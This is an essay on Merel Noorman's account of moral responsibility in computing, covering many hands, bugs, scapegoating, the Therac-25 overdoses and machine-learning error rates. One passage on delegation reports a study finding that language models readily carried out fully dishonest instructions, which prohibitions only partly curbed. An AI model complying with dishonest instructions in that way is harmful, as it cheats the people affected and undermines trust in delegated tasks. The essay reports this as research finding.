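# Merel Noorman on the problem of many hands and other barriers to responsibility in computing

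## What responsibility requires and how computing gets in the way

A person is morally responsible for an outcome when others can appropriately blame or praise her for it. Philosophers usually explain the idea with simple cases, in which one person acts and someone nearby is affected. Computing doesn't fit these cases well, because dozens of people may write a program, strangers may run it years later in places its makers never see, and it may behave in ways none of them expected. Ethicists of computing have long debated who should be held responsible when such a program causes harm.

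Merel Noorman wrote the main survey of that debate, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), and revised it substantially in February 2023. Noorman has a background in artificial intelligence, science and technology studies and the philosophy of technology, and is now associate professor of Responsible AI, according to the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' profile *Merel Noorman*. Noorman and Mario Verdicchio also edited a volume in honour of Deborah G. Johnson, whose handbook helped set the agenda of computer ethics. Their *Editors' Introduction* (Verdicchio and Noorman 2025) describes algorithmic accountability as the theme that connects the chapters.

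### Three conditions

Philosophers disagree about what moral responsibility is and about whether it needs free will. Noorman does not try to settle this. The entry starts from three conditions that, in Noorman's view, most accounts share:

1. Causal contribution: a causal connection runs from the person to the outcome, and usually the person had some control over it. A guest who went home at nine did not break the vase that the cat knocked over at ten.
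2. Ability to consider the consequences: the person knows what her actions may lead to and can think about it. A host who serves walnut cake to a visitor who never mentioned an allergy has an excuse.
3. Freedom to act: the person can freely choose what she does. A driver whose car a lorry shoves into a cyclist did not choose to hit anyone.

Noorman explains the causal condition in terms of control, since it makes no sense to blame someone for an accident she could not have avoided by acting differently. A person can therefore meet the condition by failing to act. In the entry's opening example, a woman sees someone drowning, and we praise her if she pulls the person out and blame her if she refuses to help. If she refused, she would meet the condition because she could have changed what happened, even though she did not push the person into the water.

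Noorman adjusted the explanation of the second condition in the 2023 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. Under the earlier wording, blame is unfair if people "could not have known" that their actions might lead to harm. The current wording is "could not have reasonably known", though the summary list keeps the old phrase. The extra word widens the excuse a little, since a developer who could have found a flaw only by testing for ten years could have known about it, but not reasonably. Applying the condition therefore requires some view of how much care to expect from people who build and use software.

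Noorman writes that freedom to act is probably the most important condition for responsibility, and one of the most contested. In everyday life it mostly means that nobody forced or coerced the person. In philosophy it can also mean that the person acts on their own authentic thoughts and motives. Both kinds of freedom come in degrees, and we credit an adult with more than a child. Engineers use "autonomy" differently, to mean a machine's ability to carry out complex tasks for long periods without a human in the loop, and a robot can have a lot of this ability without any moral freedom.

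### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility can be backward-looking, as when people ask who was at fault for an accident and who deserves punishment, or forward-looking, as when they ask what duties a person has. Noorman thinks computing complicates both kinds. People often use technology in ways its designers did not foresee, which makes it harder to trace a harm to its origin and harder for designers to know what they should guard against.

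Moral responsibility differs from two related ideas, one of which is accountability. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum was mainly responsible for drawing these distinctions, in "Computing and Accountability", a 1994 article that Weckert (2007) reprinted in *Computer Ethics*. She treats accountability as an obligation to answer for a harm or a risk, which can fall on everyone who contributed. The article opens with a teacher who demands to know who hit her in the ear with a spitball, and a boy raises his hand. Nobody yet knows whether he was aiming at her or whether his classmates goaded him, and those facts matter for deciding what response is just. But by stepping forward to answer for what he did, the boy has already done what accountability requires.

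Liability is an obligation, usually legal, to pay compensation or take a punishment. Nissenbaum is mainly concerned with compensation, which is based on the victim's injury. The size of the injury determines the sum, several parties can share the cost, and once one party has paid in full, the others no longer have to pay. Accountability does not divide this way, so if five people are accountable for a harm, each may be fully accountable.

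Liability can also fall on people who did nothing wrong. Under strict liability, the owner of a circus tiger pays for the injuries it causes after an escape, however good the cage was, and no one has to establish blame. Noorman blurs this slightly in her summary by describing liability as a search for someone to take the blame and compensate for the damage.

Nissenbaum illustrates the difference with the Ford Pinto. Ford's executives weighed the value of lives and injuries against the cost of improving the car's design, and Nissenbaum is sure they would have decided differently had they been thinking about accountability to society. She is guessing about the executives, but the distinction holds even if she is wrong, because a company can budget for compensation in advance and still be accountable for the harm it causes.

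### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Nissenbaum believed that accountability was eroding as computers spread, and used the philosopher Joel Feinberg's analysis of blame to explain why. Feinberg held that people are to blame for a harm when they caused it and were at fault in doing so. Their action need only be one significant cause among several, and fault includes negligence and recklessness as well as intent. Nissenbaum's example is Robert Morris, whose Internet worm did widespread damage because of a bug in his code. Morris had not intended the damage, but few people thought that was enough to excuse him.

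Feinberg's full analysis also requires that the harm be the sort that the fault made likely, a condition Kari Gwen Coleman sets out in an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2004). If the ceiling falls on a patient during an operation, a drunk surgeon is at fault for operating drunk but not for the injury the ceiling causes.

Nissenbaum then named four barriers to accountability:

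- The problem of many hands: so many people contribute to a system that it is difficult to determine who is responsible for what. The usual example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s.
- Bugs: errors in the modelling, design or coding of software. Programmers and users alike regard them as inevitable, and so tend to excuse the harm they cause.
- The computer as scapegoat: people blame the machine and look no further.
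- Ownership without liability: companies claim property rights in their software while disclaiming responsibility for what it does.

Nissenbaum returned to the list a quarter of a century later in a paper on machine learning that she co-wrote, *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022). It describes the original worry as a fear that too often nobody would step forward, sometimes from puzzlement and sometimes from intentional avoidance. The two call for different remedies, because an investigation can resolve puzzlement but won't do much about a company that knows what it did and is avoiding responsibility.

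Using the computer as a scapegoat is an easier problem to deal with than many hands and bugs, which raise hard questions about causes and foresight. Nissenbaum argues that people are tempted to blame the computer because it can seem to meet both parts of Feinberg's analysis. It is often closer to the harm than any person is, though this proves little, since we don't excuse a murderer on the ground that the bullet entered the victim's head. It also does work that people in positions of responsibility used to do, such as approving loans, so we start to credit it with intentions.

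Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 male computer science students and found that 83% attributed decision-making or intentions to computers, while 21% consistently held computers morally responsible for errors. The study is old and its sample is small and narrow, but it suggests that even people who know how computers work can blame the machine.

Blaming the computer doesn't seem to take any responsibility away from people. Noorman reports that most philosophers refuse to call current computers moral agents if that means holding them morally responsible. Even if those philosophers are wrong, holding a computer responsible would not leave people with less responsibility. The bank that installed a faulty loan program would still have caused the bad loans and could still have tested the program first. Nissenbaum makes the related point that we should not wait to decide who is accountable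 until we settle the metaphysical question of whether computers really decide or think.

Under ownership without liability, the owner is easy to identify because their name is on the box. Nissenbaum quotes an Apple licence under which the customer takes on "the entire risk" as to the software's quality and performance. She contrasts this with ordinary property, where the owner of a dog that escapes and bites a passer-by has to answer for the bite. Owners are typically in the best position to control what they own, and a software producer is in the best position to improve the program before releasing it. Although a disclaimer may change who pays, it cannot change the facts on which moral responsibility depends: who wrote the code, what they could have foreseen and whether they were free to do better.

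### What Noorman changed

Coleman had built the central part of the 2004 entry around Nissenbaum's list and added two barriers from other authors. One was that norms are poorly articulated. If nobody has spelled out what each party must do, it is hard to tell an innocent bug from a negligent one. The other was the assumption that technology is ethically neutral, which keeps people from noticing that they must answer for their choice of technology. Coleman also planned a section of case studies but left only a placeholder.

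Noorman's entry replaced Coleman's in 2012 and is organized differently. Noorman sorts the difficulties by the three conditions and works through cases under each. The problem of many hands appears under causal contribution, along with the distance that computers put between people and the effects of their actions. Nissenbaum's full list appears only near the end, in a discussion of responsibility as a social practice. Coleman's two additions are kept but separated. Missing conventions are covered under the ability to consider consequences, and ethical neutrality is presented as a misconception among programmers. The 2023 revision kept this structure and added newer material, including the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft and the term "automation bias".

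Noorman does not match the barriers to the conditions one by one. A rough matching is possible all the same.

| Barrier | What it does, according to Cooper and colleagues | Condition it bears on most |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Obscures who caused the harm | Causal contribution |
| Bugs | Obscures whether an error was a faulty action | Ability to consider the consequences |
| Computer as scapegoat | Obscures which people should answer | Causal contribution |
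| Ownership without liability | Cuts accountability off from blame | None |

No barrier in the table bears mainly on freedom to act, because the barriers come from an analysis of blame as causation plus fault. Fault presupposes a free agent, as Cooper and colleagues remark in a note, so that analysis has no separate place for freedom. Nissenbaum mentions a person's capacity to control her actions but sets it aside as having no bearing on computing. The largest difference in substance between Nissenbaum's account and Noorman's is that Noorman thinks computing does bear on freedom, because automation can leave officials and operators with little say over decisions they used to make.

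### The argument and its weak point

Noorman does not number the steps, but the argument of the entry's first part runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she contributed to it causally, could consider the consequences and was free to act.
2. Computing complicates each of these conditions.
3. Therefore, when people act with computers, moral responsibility is harder to assign.

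"Complicates" could mean that computing makes it harder to find out whether a person meets a condition for responsibility, or that it causes her not to meet the condition, or to meet it only in part. Noorman uses both ideas. The entry claims that computer technologies "can obscure the causal connections" between actions and consequences, which makes it harder to tell whether someone meets the causal condition. It also claims that computing can constrain a person's choices and so affect how far we can hold her responsible. Such constraints affect whether she meets the freedom condition, however well we know the facts.

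The conclusion follows on either reading, but it does not follow that nobody is responsible, and Noorman does not say so. Of the Therac-25 and the 737 MAX, Noorman writes that "many actors could have acted differently", and that the difficulty is identifying the right person to answer and make amends. The entry also describes a responsibility gap, in which we can less and less reasonably hold people responsible for machines they cannot control, but presents this as Andreas Matthias's view. There is also a logical reason for caution, since the three conditions apply to one person at a time. Showing that an operator had no choice excuses the operator but leaves open what the designer knew or what the manager decided.

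Noorman also concludes that these difficulties indicate the limits of conventional ethical frameworks, which seem to suit individuals whose actions have directly visible consequences. The rest of the entry therefore surveys proposals to rethink moral agency or responsibility itself. Whether we need such proposals depends on which reading of "complicates" is correct. If computing only hides who is responsible, the old conditions for responsibility are sound and we need better records and more willingness to investigate, but better records will not help if computing removes responsibility.

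So each barrier needs the same test, which is whether an imagined investigator with every document, log and memory that bears on an accident could name people who meet all three conditions. If she could, the barrier had only hidden their responsibility. Anyone who still fails a condition has a real excuse, and the investigator must turn to the next contributor. She has found a case in which nobody is responsible only if every contributor has such an excuse.

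## Many hands and distance: who caused the harm

An investigator has to find out who contributed to a harm before she can ask what those people knew or whether they were free to act otherwise. When computers are involved, a great many people have often contributed. The political scientist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. He argued that so many officials have a part in a government's decisions that it is difficult even in principle to say who is responsible for the results.

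### Two versions of the problem

Writers on computing use Thompson's phrase for two different problems. Noorman, in her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, uses it for cases where the people responsible exist but are hard to identify. Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart, in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (2015), use it for a stronger problem, in which we can reasonably hold a group morally responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any of its members responsible.

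Suppose ten engineers each approve a small increase in the load on a bridge. Each increase is safe by itself, but together they bring the bridge down. Each engineer sees only her own approval form and could not reasonably have known what would happen, so all ten have an excuse. The group still seems to have done something wrong, because it had all the forms and never compared them.

Better records would solve Noorman's problem but not the bridge case, where we already know who did what. But cases like the bridge are rarer than they seem. Somebody decided that the engineers should work from separate forms, and if she could have foreseen the danger, she is individually responsible. To show that only the group is responsible, we need an excuse for the people who organised the work as well as for the people who did it.

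*A Tech Blame Game*, an essay from the New England Board of Higher Education, recommends thinking about technological harms in terms of collective responsibility, since singling out one person can make her a scapegoat and obscure serious problems. That is a good reason to keep investigating after identifying one person, but it doesn't show that there are no responsible individuals to find.

Noorman also reports that the philosopher Luciano Floridi accepts that morally neutral actions by several people can add up to a harm. He proposes starting from the harm to the victim, identifying who was causally accountable for it, and adjusting their behaviour whatever they intended. This would let us respond to the bridge collapse without finding anyone at fault. But it assigns something closer to strict liability than to blame, so it leaves open whether anyone was morally responsible in the ordinary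 sense.

### Where the hands come from

Nissenbaum found the problem at four levels, which Cooper and colleagues summarise:

1. Organisations: a company or agency produces the software, and no single person makes all the decisions about it.
2. Modules: different teams write different parts, and some parts come from outside.
3. Interacting systems: a program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable or fit together badly.
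4. Hardware: when software controls a machine, it is hard to tell whether the fault lies in the code, the machine or the connection between them.

Machine learning increases the number of people involved. For a system that approves loans, one group defines the task and collects the data, another chooses a type of model, and a third trains many versions and keeps the one that scores best on some measure, such as average accuracy. Others monitor the system once a bank is using it. If the model treats some applicants unfairly, the bias may have come from the data and grown when the developers chose among versions.

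Many developers also start from a model that someone else has trained. Cooper and colleagues give the example of BERT, a language model that a large company released and smaller ones could adapt. The makers of such a model don't know every way others will use it, and the people who adapt it had no part in the original choices. The borrowed model is also the work of many hands, so the same problem arises within it. It is also unclear how makers and adapters should divide the work of checking the model. The makers could state the limits of appropriate use, or the adapters could test whether the model suits their purpose.

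Cooper and colleagues nonetheless call the tracing of such harms "an addressable technical challenge". This is plausible when the aim is to find causes. A bank with good records could learn from them which dataset led its model to reject the wrong people, but not whether the person who compiled the dataset should have expected a bank to use it.

### The Therac-25

The standard example of many hands is the Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed what happened from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, made the machines, and hospitals in the United States and Canada had eleven of them. A typical single treatment delivers around 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation, but six patients received far more.

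| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer in November; had severe hip damage from the overdose |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower | Survived with scarring and minor disability |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died of complications five months later |
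| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died on 1 May |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died of complications in April |

Noorman's count of three deaths is therefore correct if it includes deaths that the overdoses contributed to. The last of the three patients already had terminal cancer, and his survivors alleged in court that the overdose had shortened his life.

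The operator at Tyler meant to type "e" for electrons, typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, and moved the cursor back up to correct it. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets. If she finished the correction within that time, one part of the program registered the change but another did not. The turntable that placed equipment in the beam's path moved to the electron position, while the beam kept its X-ray settings. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, discovered this by working with the operator and practising until he could type fast enough to trigger the error. AECL could not reproduce the error until Hager explained that the correction had to be typed quickly.

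A different fault caused the second Yakima overdose. The program added one to a counter each time it ran a set-up routine, and it checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter's maximum was 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" at that moment. Leveson and Turner could not establish which errors caused the first three accidents.

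Both known faults could have been harmless. The older Therac-20 contained the same bug that caused the Tyler overdoses, but independent circuits kept its beam from turning on. At the University of Chicago, students learning on a Therac-20 kept blowing its fuses, and the physicist Frank Borger traced the trouble to their unusual ways of editing the screen. AECL had chosen not to duplicate all of this protective hardware in the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justifying the figure.

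During the first Tyler accident the screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the sheet on the machine explained only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant a dose either too high or too low. According to Noorman, one operator saw so many cryptic messages that she stopped paying them much attention, and so did not foresee an overdose. This is a little hard on the operator, because the display also showed that the machine had delivered 6 units out of 202, which would have led even an attentive reader to suspect an underdose. She pressed the key to proceed, as operators routinely did, and the beam hit the patient again as he was getting up to find help. She could not see or hear him because the video display was unplugged that day and the audio monitor was broken.

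AECL's response made things worse. When Tim Still, the physicist at the Marietta hospital, asked whether the machine could have failed to spread its beam, AECL's engineers replied that this was impossible. In *Fatal Dose*, Still recalls that the company also phoned to warn him that such talk was libel unless he had proof. After the Hamilton accident, AECL suspected a faulty switch but never reproduced the failure. It announced that its repair had made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", a figure the staff at Yakima later gave as a reason they had not suspected an overdose. In February 1986, AECL sent them two pages of reasons why the machine could not have caused the injury, and added that there had apparently been no similar cases. Hager says AECL told him a month later that it knew of no overexposures.

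### Who meets the conditions?

Although the Therac-25 is a classic case of many hands, a single person developed its software. Leveson and Turner explain in *Therac-25 software development and design* that this programmer worked in assembly language over several years, starting from the code of an older machine, and left AECL in 1986. AECL employees questioned by lawyers could not describe the programmer's education or experience, and the parties settled the lawsuit before the lawyers could take the programmer's testimony. Most of the others involved were managers, hospital staff and regulators.

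| Party | Causal contribution | Ability to consider the consequences | Freedom to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | Yes: wrote the faulty code | Unclear: the errors broke basic rules of software engineering, but the programmer's training is unknown | Unclear: so are the programmer's deadlines and authority |
| Manufacturer (AECL's managers) | Yes: left out hardware protection and kept the machine on the market | Yes, and more so over time: AECL knew of the Hamilton injury by summer 1985 | Yes: AECL could add hardware, and eventually did |
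| Operator at Tyler | Yes: turned on the beam and pressed the key to proceed | No: the display reported an underdose | In part: she could have stopped, but proceeding was standard procedure |
| Regulators | Yes, by omission: let treatment continue | In part: Canadian officials saw some of the dangers, but US hospitals had no duty to report accidents | Mostly: they could demand changes, and later did |

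The regulators' record is mixed. In November 1985 Canadian officials asked AECL to make the machine suspend treatment after certain malfunctions, instead of letting operators press a key to proceed. AECL only cut the number of retries from five to three. The officials' requests were still pending when the Tyler accidents happened. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had let AECL sell the machine as substantially equivalent to existing ones, but it acted firmly once Texas reported the overdoses.

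The case against AECL's managers is the strongest, and each accident strengthens it. In June 1985 they could still have claimed to be surprised. By January 1987 two patients at Tyler had died, and AECL's quality assurance manager said that changes planned but not yet installed would have prevented the latest overdose. The conditions apply to people, not companies, so an investigator would still have to find out which managers read the complaints and who decided to leave the machines running. The public record would have been little help because, as Leveson points out in *Medical Devices*, nobody officially investigated the accidents. Missing records and out-of-court settlements hid much of the responsibility, but there is no sign that everyone had an excuse.

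Noorman's newer example is the two 737 MAX crashes in late 2018 and early 2019. Investigators pointed to design errors, human errors, organisational culture and lack of training.

### Should we look for a culprit?

Noorman reports that Leveson and Turner found it hard to blame a single person for the Therac-25, but their warning is mainly about causes. They call it a serious mistake to attribute an accident to one cause, and they find "human error" an unhelpful explanation because almost every factor in an accident is somebody's error. They also say they did not set out to criticise AECL or anyone else. Their focus on causes is sensible if the aim is to prevent the next accident. For example, disabling the cursor key after the accidents at Tyler did not fix the counter that failed at Yakima.

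Nissenbaum replies that if we stop looking for responsible people whenever a case is complicated, we accept accidents that nobody answers for. The engineers' point about causes doesn't require us to stop, because an accident with eight causes may be the fault of eight people.

Donald Gotterbarn, a computer scientist whose 2001 article Weckert reprinted, finds a paradox in the way developers use many hands as an excuse. They list several people who each failed to do their job, then conclude that none of them is responsible. In his example, a consultant's firm builds an accounting system for a government. The consultant never properly understands the task, the government's manager fails to involve the clerks who will use the system, and the designer never shows the clerks her screens. As a result, the clerks have to jump between several screens to enter one form.

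Gotterbarn's remedy comes from the philosopher John Ladd, who distinguished negative from positive responsibility. Negative responsibility concerns blame and the excuses that exempt people from it. Positive responsibility is an obligation to consider how one's actions affect others. Several people can each bear it in full, so no one can escape it by blaming a colleague.

Positive responsibility also extends beyond the job description. Gotterbarn describes a programmer who wrote software to move an X-ray device up and down a pole. A technician told a patient to get off the table, but the patient didn't hear, and the device came down and crushed him. The programmer had solved the problem exactly as assigned, but positive responsibility would have required asking whether anyone might be under the device.

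This helps more before an accident than after one. A grieving family wants to know who should answer for the death and make amends, and a list of everyone who ought to have taken care doesn't show how much each failure counted. It is also unclear how far the obligation extends. Noorman asks whether phone manufacturers should have anticipated that people would use their products in roadside bombs. She reports Kirsten Martin's answer that a company selling a system for a particular setting, such as risk scores for courts, takes on responsibility for its ethical implications there. Noorman notes that this leaves open the question of responsibility in other settings.

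When everyone shares an obligation, each person may leave it to somebody else. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci speak of an active responsibility gap when people are not aware, capable or motivated enough to do what they should. FDA investigators found, for example, that AECL lacked a mechanism for following up reports of suspected accidents. Telling all its employees to care about patients would not have fixed this unless someone also had the job of reading the reports.

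### Distance in time and space

The operator at Tyler sat just outside the treatment room, but with the monitors out of action, she could not tell that her patient was hurt. Noorman draws on 1990 work by Batya Friedman to argue that distance in time and space adds to the problem of many hands. The entry describes three effects of distance that matter for responsibility in different ways.

Distance can obscure the causal chain between an action and its results, which makes contributors harder to identify but does not change what they contributed. It can also weaken a person's sense of responsibility, which may change how she behaves but does not make her less responsible. Finally, distance can make it harder for her to know what her action will do. That can excuse her, provided she could not reasonably have found out more.

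When a drone pilot fires from a ground station halfway around the world, there are few causal steps between the pilot and the harm, so the pilot's contribution need not be hard to establish. The other two effects are more plausible. Mark Coeckelbergh argued in 2013 that fighting through a screen hides the opponent's face and body, and so removes a psychological barrier to killing. But he added that surveillance cameras partly reverse this, because they let pilots see the person on the ground as a human being again. Noorman likewise notes that remote-controlled robots can give their operators information they would otherwise lack. A pilot may still have an excuse if the camera could not show who was inside a building, but that excuse depends on what the pilot could see and find out, not on the distance.

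The designers of automated decisions fit Noorman's description better. They decide in advance how a system will treat people who may apply for a loan or a benefit years later, and they rarely see the results. Other people may have changed the program in the meantime, which makes it even harder to trace who caused a harm unless someone has kept the old versions. Designers often don't know what harm their system does, but they can learn more by testing it and checking its decisions after release. Their ignorance excuses them only for harms that reasonable checks would have missed.

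People can also distance themselves from a decision when they are next to the person it affects. In a 1992 article that Weckert also reprinted, Friedman and Peter Kahn discuss APACHE, a computer model for determining when to withdraw life support, which doctors had not yet used clinically. At least some of its developers wanted it only to advise. Friedman and Kahn argue that if the program switched off the equipment itself, hospital staff could numb themselves to the decision to end a patient's life.

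Recent experiments suggest that delegation can weaken people's scruples. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid participants more for reporting higher die rolls. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. When they delegated to a machine by setting its goal on a scale from accuracy to profit, between 12% and 16% were honest. According to the preprint, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, requests for cheating rose whether people chose to delegate or had to. In further tests, Köbis and colleagues found that language models were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

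These participants had no excuse, because they chose the setting, could see that a machine set to maximize profit would misreport the rolls, and were free to ask for accuracy.

It is less clear that machines are the source of the problem. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) found that delegation made people more cooperative in a game where a group has to avoid a shared loss. The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which people who had to divide money through a human agent tended to choose agents who would give the least away. How vague the instructions are allowed to be may matter more than whether a person or a machine receives them.

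## Bugs and unpredictability: who could have foreseen the harm

Someone who helped cause a harm has an excuse if she could not reasonably have known it might happen. Software developers' standard version of this excuse is that every large program contains bugs and nobody can find them all before release, so nobody is to blame when one hurts someone.

### Are bugs like bad weather?

Nissenbaum thought that people accept this excuse too easily. Cooper and colleagues quote the words she collected for bugs in 1996, such as "inevitable" and "natural hazards of any substantial system". If a bug is like a hailstorm, the person it injures has had bad luck and nobody has to answer for it. The reasoning seems to be this:

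1. Every large program contains some errors that its makers cannot find before release.
2. It is unfair to blame people for what they could not have prevented.
3. Therefore, it is unfair to blame the makers for the harm that a bug causes.

The conclusion doesn't follow, though both premises are plausible. Some bugs will escape any search, but this particular bug may have been easy to find. A publisher who misspells the author's name on the cover can't excuse it by saying that all long books contain misprints. Makers who know that some bug will get through can also prepare for it without knowing which one it will be, and they are at fault if they don't. AECL failed to prepare in this way when it left protective circuits out of the Therac-25.

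The word "bug" makes the excuse easier. A University of Vermont programming text quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wanted people to say "error" instead, because "bug" suggests something that sneaked in while nobody was looking and hides the fact that a programmer made it. But calling a defect an error can blame the programmer too quickly. The newsletter essay *Defects are not the fault of programmers* points out that many of the nastiest bugs arise between components that are each correct on their own, and that others come from ambiguous requirements. In those cases the programmers may have done their work well, and the investigator should ask who decided to combine the parts and whether anyone tested them together.

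Developers also know more about their bugs than the excuse suggests. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, software always ships with bugs, so engineers continually judge which ones to fix and fairly often mark users' reports as "invalid" or "won't fix". Dismissing a report is sensible if the bug misplaces a button, but if the bug later injures someone, the company can't claim that nobody could have known about it.

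In lecture slides for computing students, Snyder (1999) gave the usual engineering answer to how much care is enough. We call engineers negligent when a building that ignored the standard specifications crumbles in a small earthquake, but not when one that met them falls in an earthquake of magnitude 9.8. Software engineers have had fewer standards to appeal to. Coleman's earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports Nissenbaum's view that people often excuse bugs because there are no clear standards of negligence. Such standards will also change over time, since a new debugging tool can make it sloppy to leave in an error that everyone once thought inevitable.

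Shay David argues in *Opening the sources of accountability* that we should expect less accountability for some bugs than for others. With some bugs, everyone agrees on what the program should have done. For example, it may fail to release memory it no longer needs, slow down and crash. A careful reader of the code can usually catch such errors. Other bugs arise because the designers' model of the world left something out. An American early-warning system once mistook radar signals reflected by the rising moon for a Soviet missile attack, and many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so nobody knew what they would do in 2000. David thinks it would be wrong to hold designers accountable for these failures in the same way, because a laboratory test compares a program with a model and cannot reveal what the model omits.

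David is right about testing but a little generous to the designers. They knew the moon existed and that the year 2000 was coming. The early programmers may not have expected anyone to still be running their programs by then. That might excuse someone who used two-digit years in 1965, but not someone who copied the format in 1995.

Drawing on the computer scientist Brian Smith, David also questions whether "bug" has a clear meaning. Suppose the people want peace. The president thinks this requires a strong defence, the defence department thinks a strong defence requires nuclear weapons, and the orders pass down until a technician has to write a program that responds differently to two-volt and four-volt signals. The program may do exactly what the technician intended and still help to start a war, so whether it contains a bug depends on whose intention we compare it with.

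### Unforeseen uses and hidden workings

A program can also cause harm because someone uses it in a way its designers did not expect. Noorman uses the term "interpretive flexibility" for the idea that a design sets conditions for what people can do, but people decide what to do with it. The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 is a good example, though it is not Noorman's. The rocket carried guidance software from the older Ariane 4. Ariane 5 flew a different path, and one of the values in the software grew too large for the space its programmers had reserved. The programmers had a good excuse, since the value would have fitted on Ariane 4. The people who moved the software to Ariane 5 knew that the new rocket was different. An inquiry board concluded that the decision to let part of the software keep running after lift-off "was not analysed or fully understood".

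An unforeseen use often excuses the designer and leaves the person who introduced it with a duty to check. It doesn't excuse a designer who could easily have guessed what people would do.

With opaque systems, the person who lacks the knowledge is usually the user. Noorman's example is the risk scores that judges in several US states use in sentencing and parole decisions. In 2016 a civil society organisation analysed the scores that one algorithm had given to 7,000 defendants. It found that the scores predicted reoffending poorly and seemed racially biased. Noorman sets aside whether these findings were correct and stresses that the investigation also showed that judges did not fully understand how the algorithm calculated the scores, partly because it was proprietary.

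A judge can hardly be expected to work out a secret formula. But she knows she hasn't been told how the score is calculated, and she can give it less weight or ask the court to stop using it. Her ignorance may excuse her for missing a particular flaw in the score, but not for treating the score as if she had checked it.

Northpointe, the company that sells the score, has a weaker excuse, because it can see the formula and has chosen to keep it secret. When critics accused the tool of bias, Northpointe replied that mathematical definitions of fairness conflict, and pointed to one under which the tool showed no bias. Cooper and colleagues treat this as a way of blaming the mathematics. The definitions do conflict, but somebody at the company still had to decide which kind of unfairness to accept, and that person could have explained the choice to the courts.

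Keeping a formula secret only hides responsibility, since an investigator with access to every document could read the formula. Some machine learning models are so complicated that even their developers can't follow how they reach a result. Reading the documents won't explain those results, but developers can still test how often a model is wrong and for whom.

### When is a wrong diagnosis negligent?

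Machine learning gives developers a new version of the old excuse. A model that learns from data will make some mistakes even if its code is correct, and many experts would call this inherent in the method. Cooper and colleagues think that such errors are more plausibly inherent than the bugs of 1996 were, and that this makes it harder to tell when somebody is at fault. They imagine a program that looks for skin cancer in images and should be right 94% of the time, according to its developers' tests.

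Suppose clinics use it on 10,000 images. At an error rate of 6%, we should expect about 600 errors. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.94 × 0.06), or about 24, so chance could easily explain any number between 550 and 650. But 700 errors would be more than four standard deviations above the expected number, and the developers could not plausibly blame bad luck. On 100 images, ten errors instead of six might well be chance. Bad luck may therefore be a reasonable excuse in the first week but not after a year, and developers need to count the errors to know whether it still is.

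If the program does worse than promised, the cause may be distribution shift, meaning that the new images differ from those in the training data, perhaps because the clinics use cheaper cameras. The developers were negligent if they knew about the cameras and didn't test the program with them, or if the clinics reported a rise in errors and nobody looked into it. In either case, calling the failure a "bug" would hide the negligence.

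Performing as promised isn't a complete defence either. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 images show cancer. A program that always answered "no cancer" would be right 95% of the time, more often than the classifier, but would miss every tumour. The 94% figure alone therefore doesn't show how many cancers the classifier misses. It can also hide poor accuracy for one group of patients. An accuracy of 95.5% for nine-tenths of patients and 80% for the rest still averages about 94%. The developers chose what to measure, and they could have measured missed cancers and accuracy for different groups of patients too.

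Randomness in training is also a poor excuse. Cooper and colleagues cite research in which changing only the order of the training images made a surprisingly large difference to how well a model detected tumours. Developers who know this can train a model several times and compare the versions before releasing one.

The most excusable error is a single misread mole, within an error rate that the developers measured properly, disclosed to the clinics and had good reason to accept. They could not have known that the program would misread this patient's mole, but they knew it would misread some, so they still have to justify releasing it. If it misses fewer cancers than the doctors who would otherwise have examined the images, they may have an excellent justification. In that case, the patient has suffered a serious harm for which nobody is to blame, as can happen when a patient dies in a well-run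 operation with known risks.

### Does inexperience excuse?

When a technology is new, people may not yet know what a careful person would do. Noorman takes an example from Batya Friedman, who wrote in 1990 about a programmer experimenting with a computer worm, a piece of code that copies itself. The programmer released it on the Internet, where it multiplied much faster than he had expected. The case closely resembles Nissenbaum's example of Robert Morris. Friedman asks whether the programmer was negligent if he did not anticipate the consequences and the computing community had little experience with worms. Noorman remarks that we wouldn't accept this excuse today, but leaves open whether he was negligent at the time.

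Inexperience excuses some failures of prediction. A programmer in the 1980s could not look up how fast worms spread. But he knew that his program was designed to copy itself, that other people depended on the network and that he had no reliable way to recall the copies. That was enough to see the risk, and he could have tested the program first on a few machines disconnected from the network. If anything, the worm's novelty was a reason to take more care, just as a chemist who has made an unfamiliar compound shouldn't pour it into a river merely because nobody has shown that it is poisonous.

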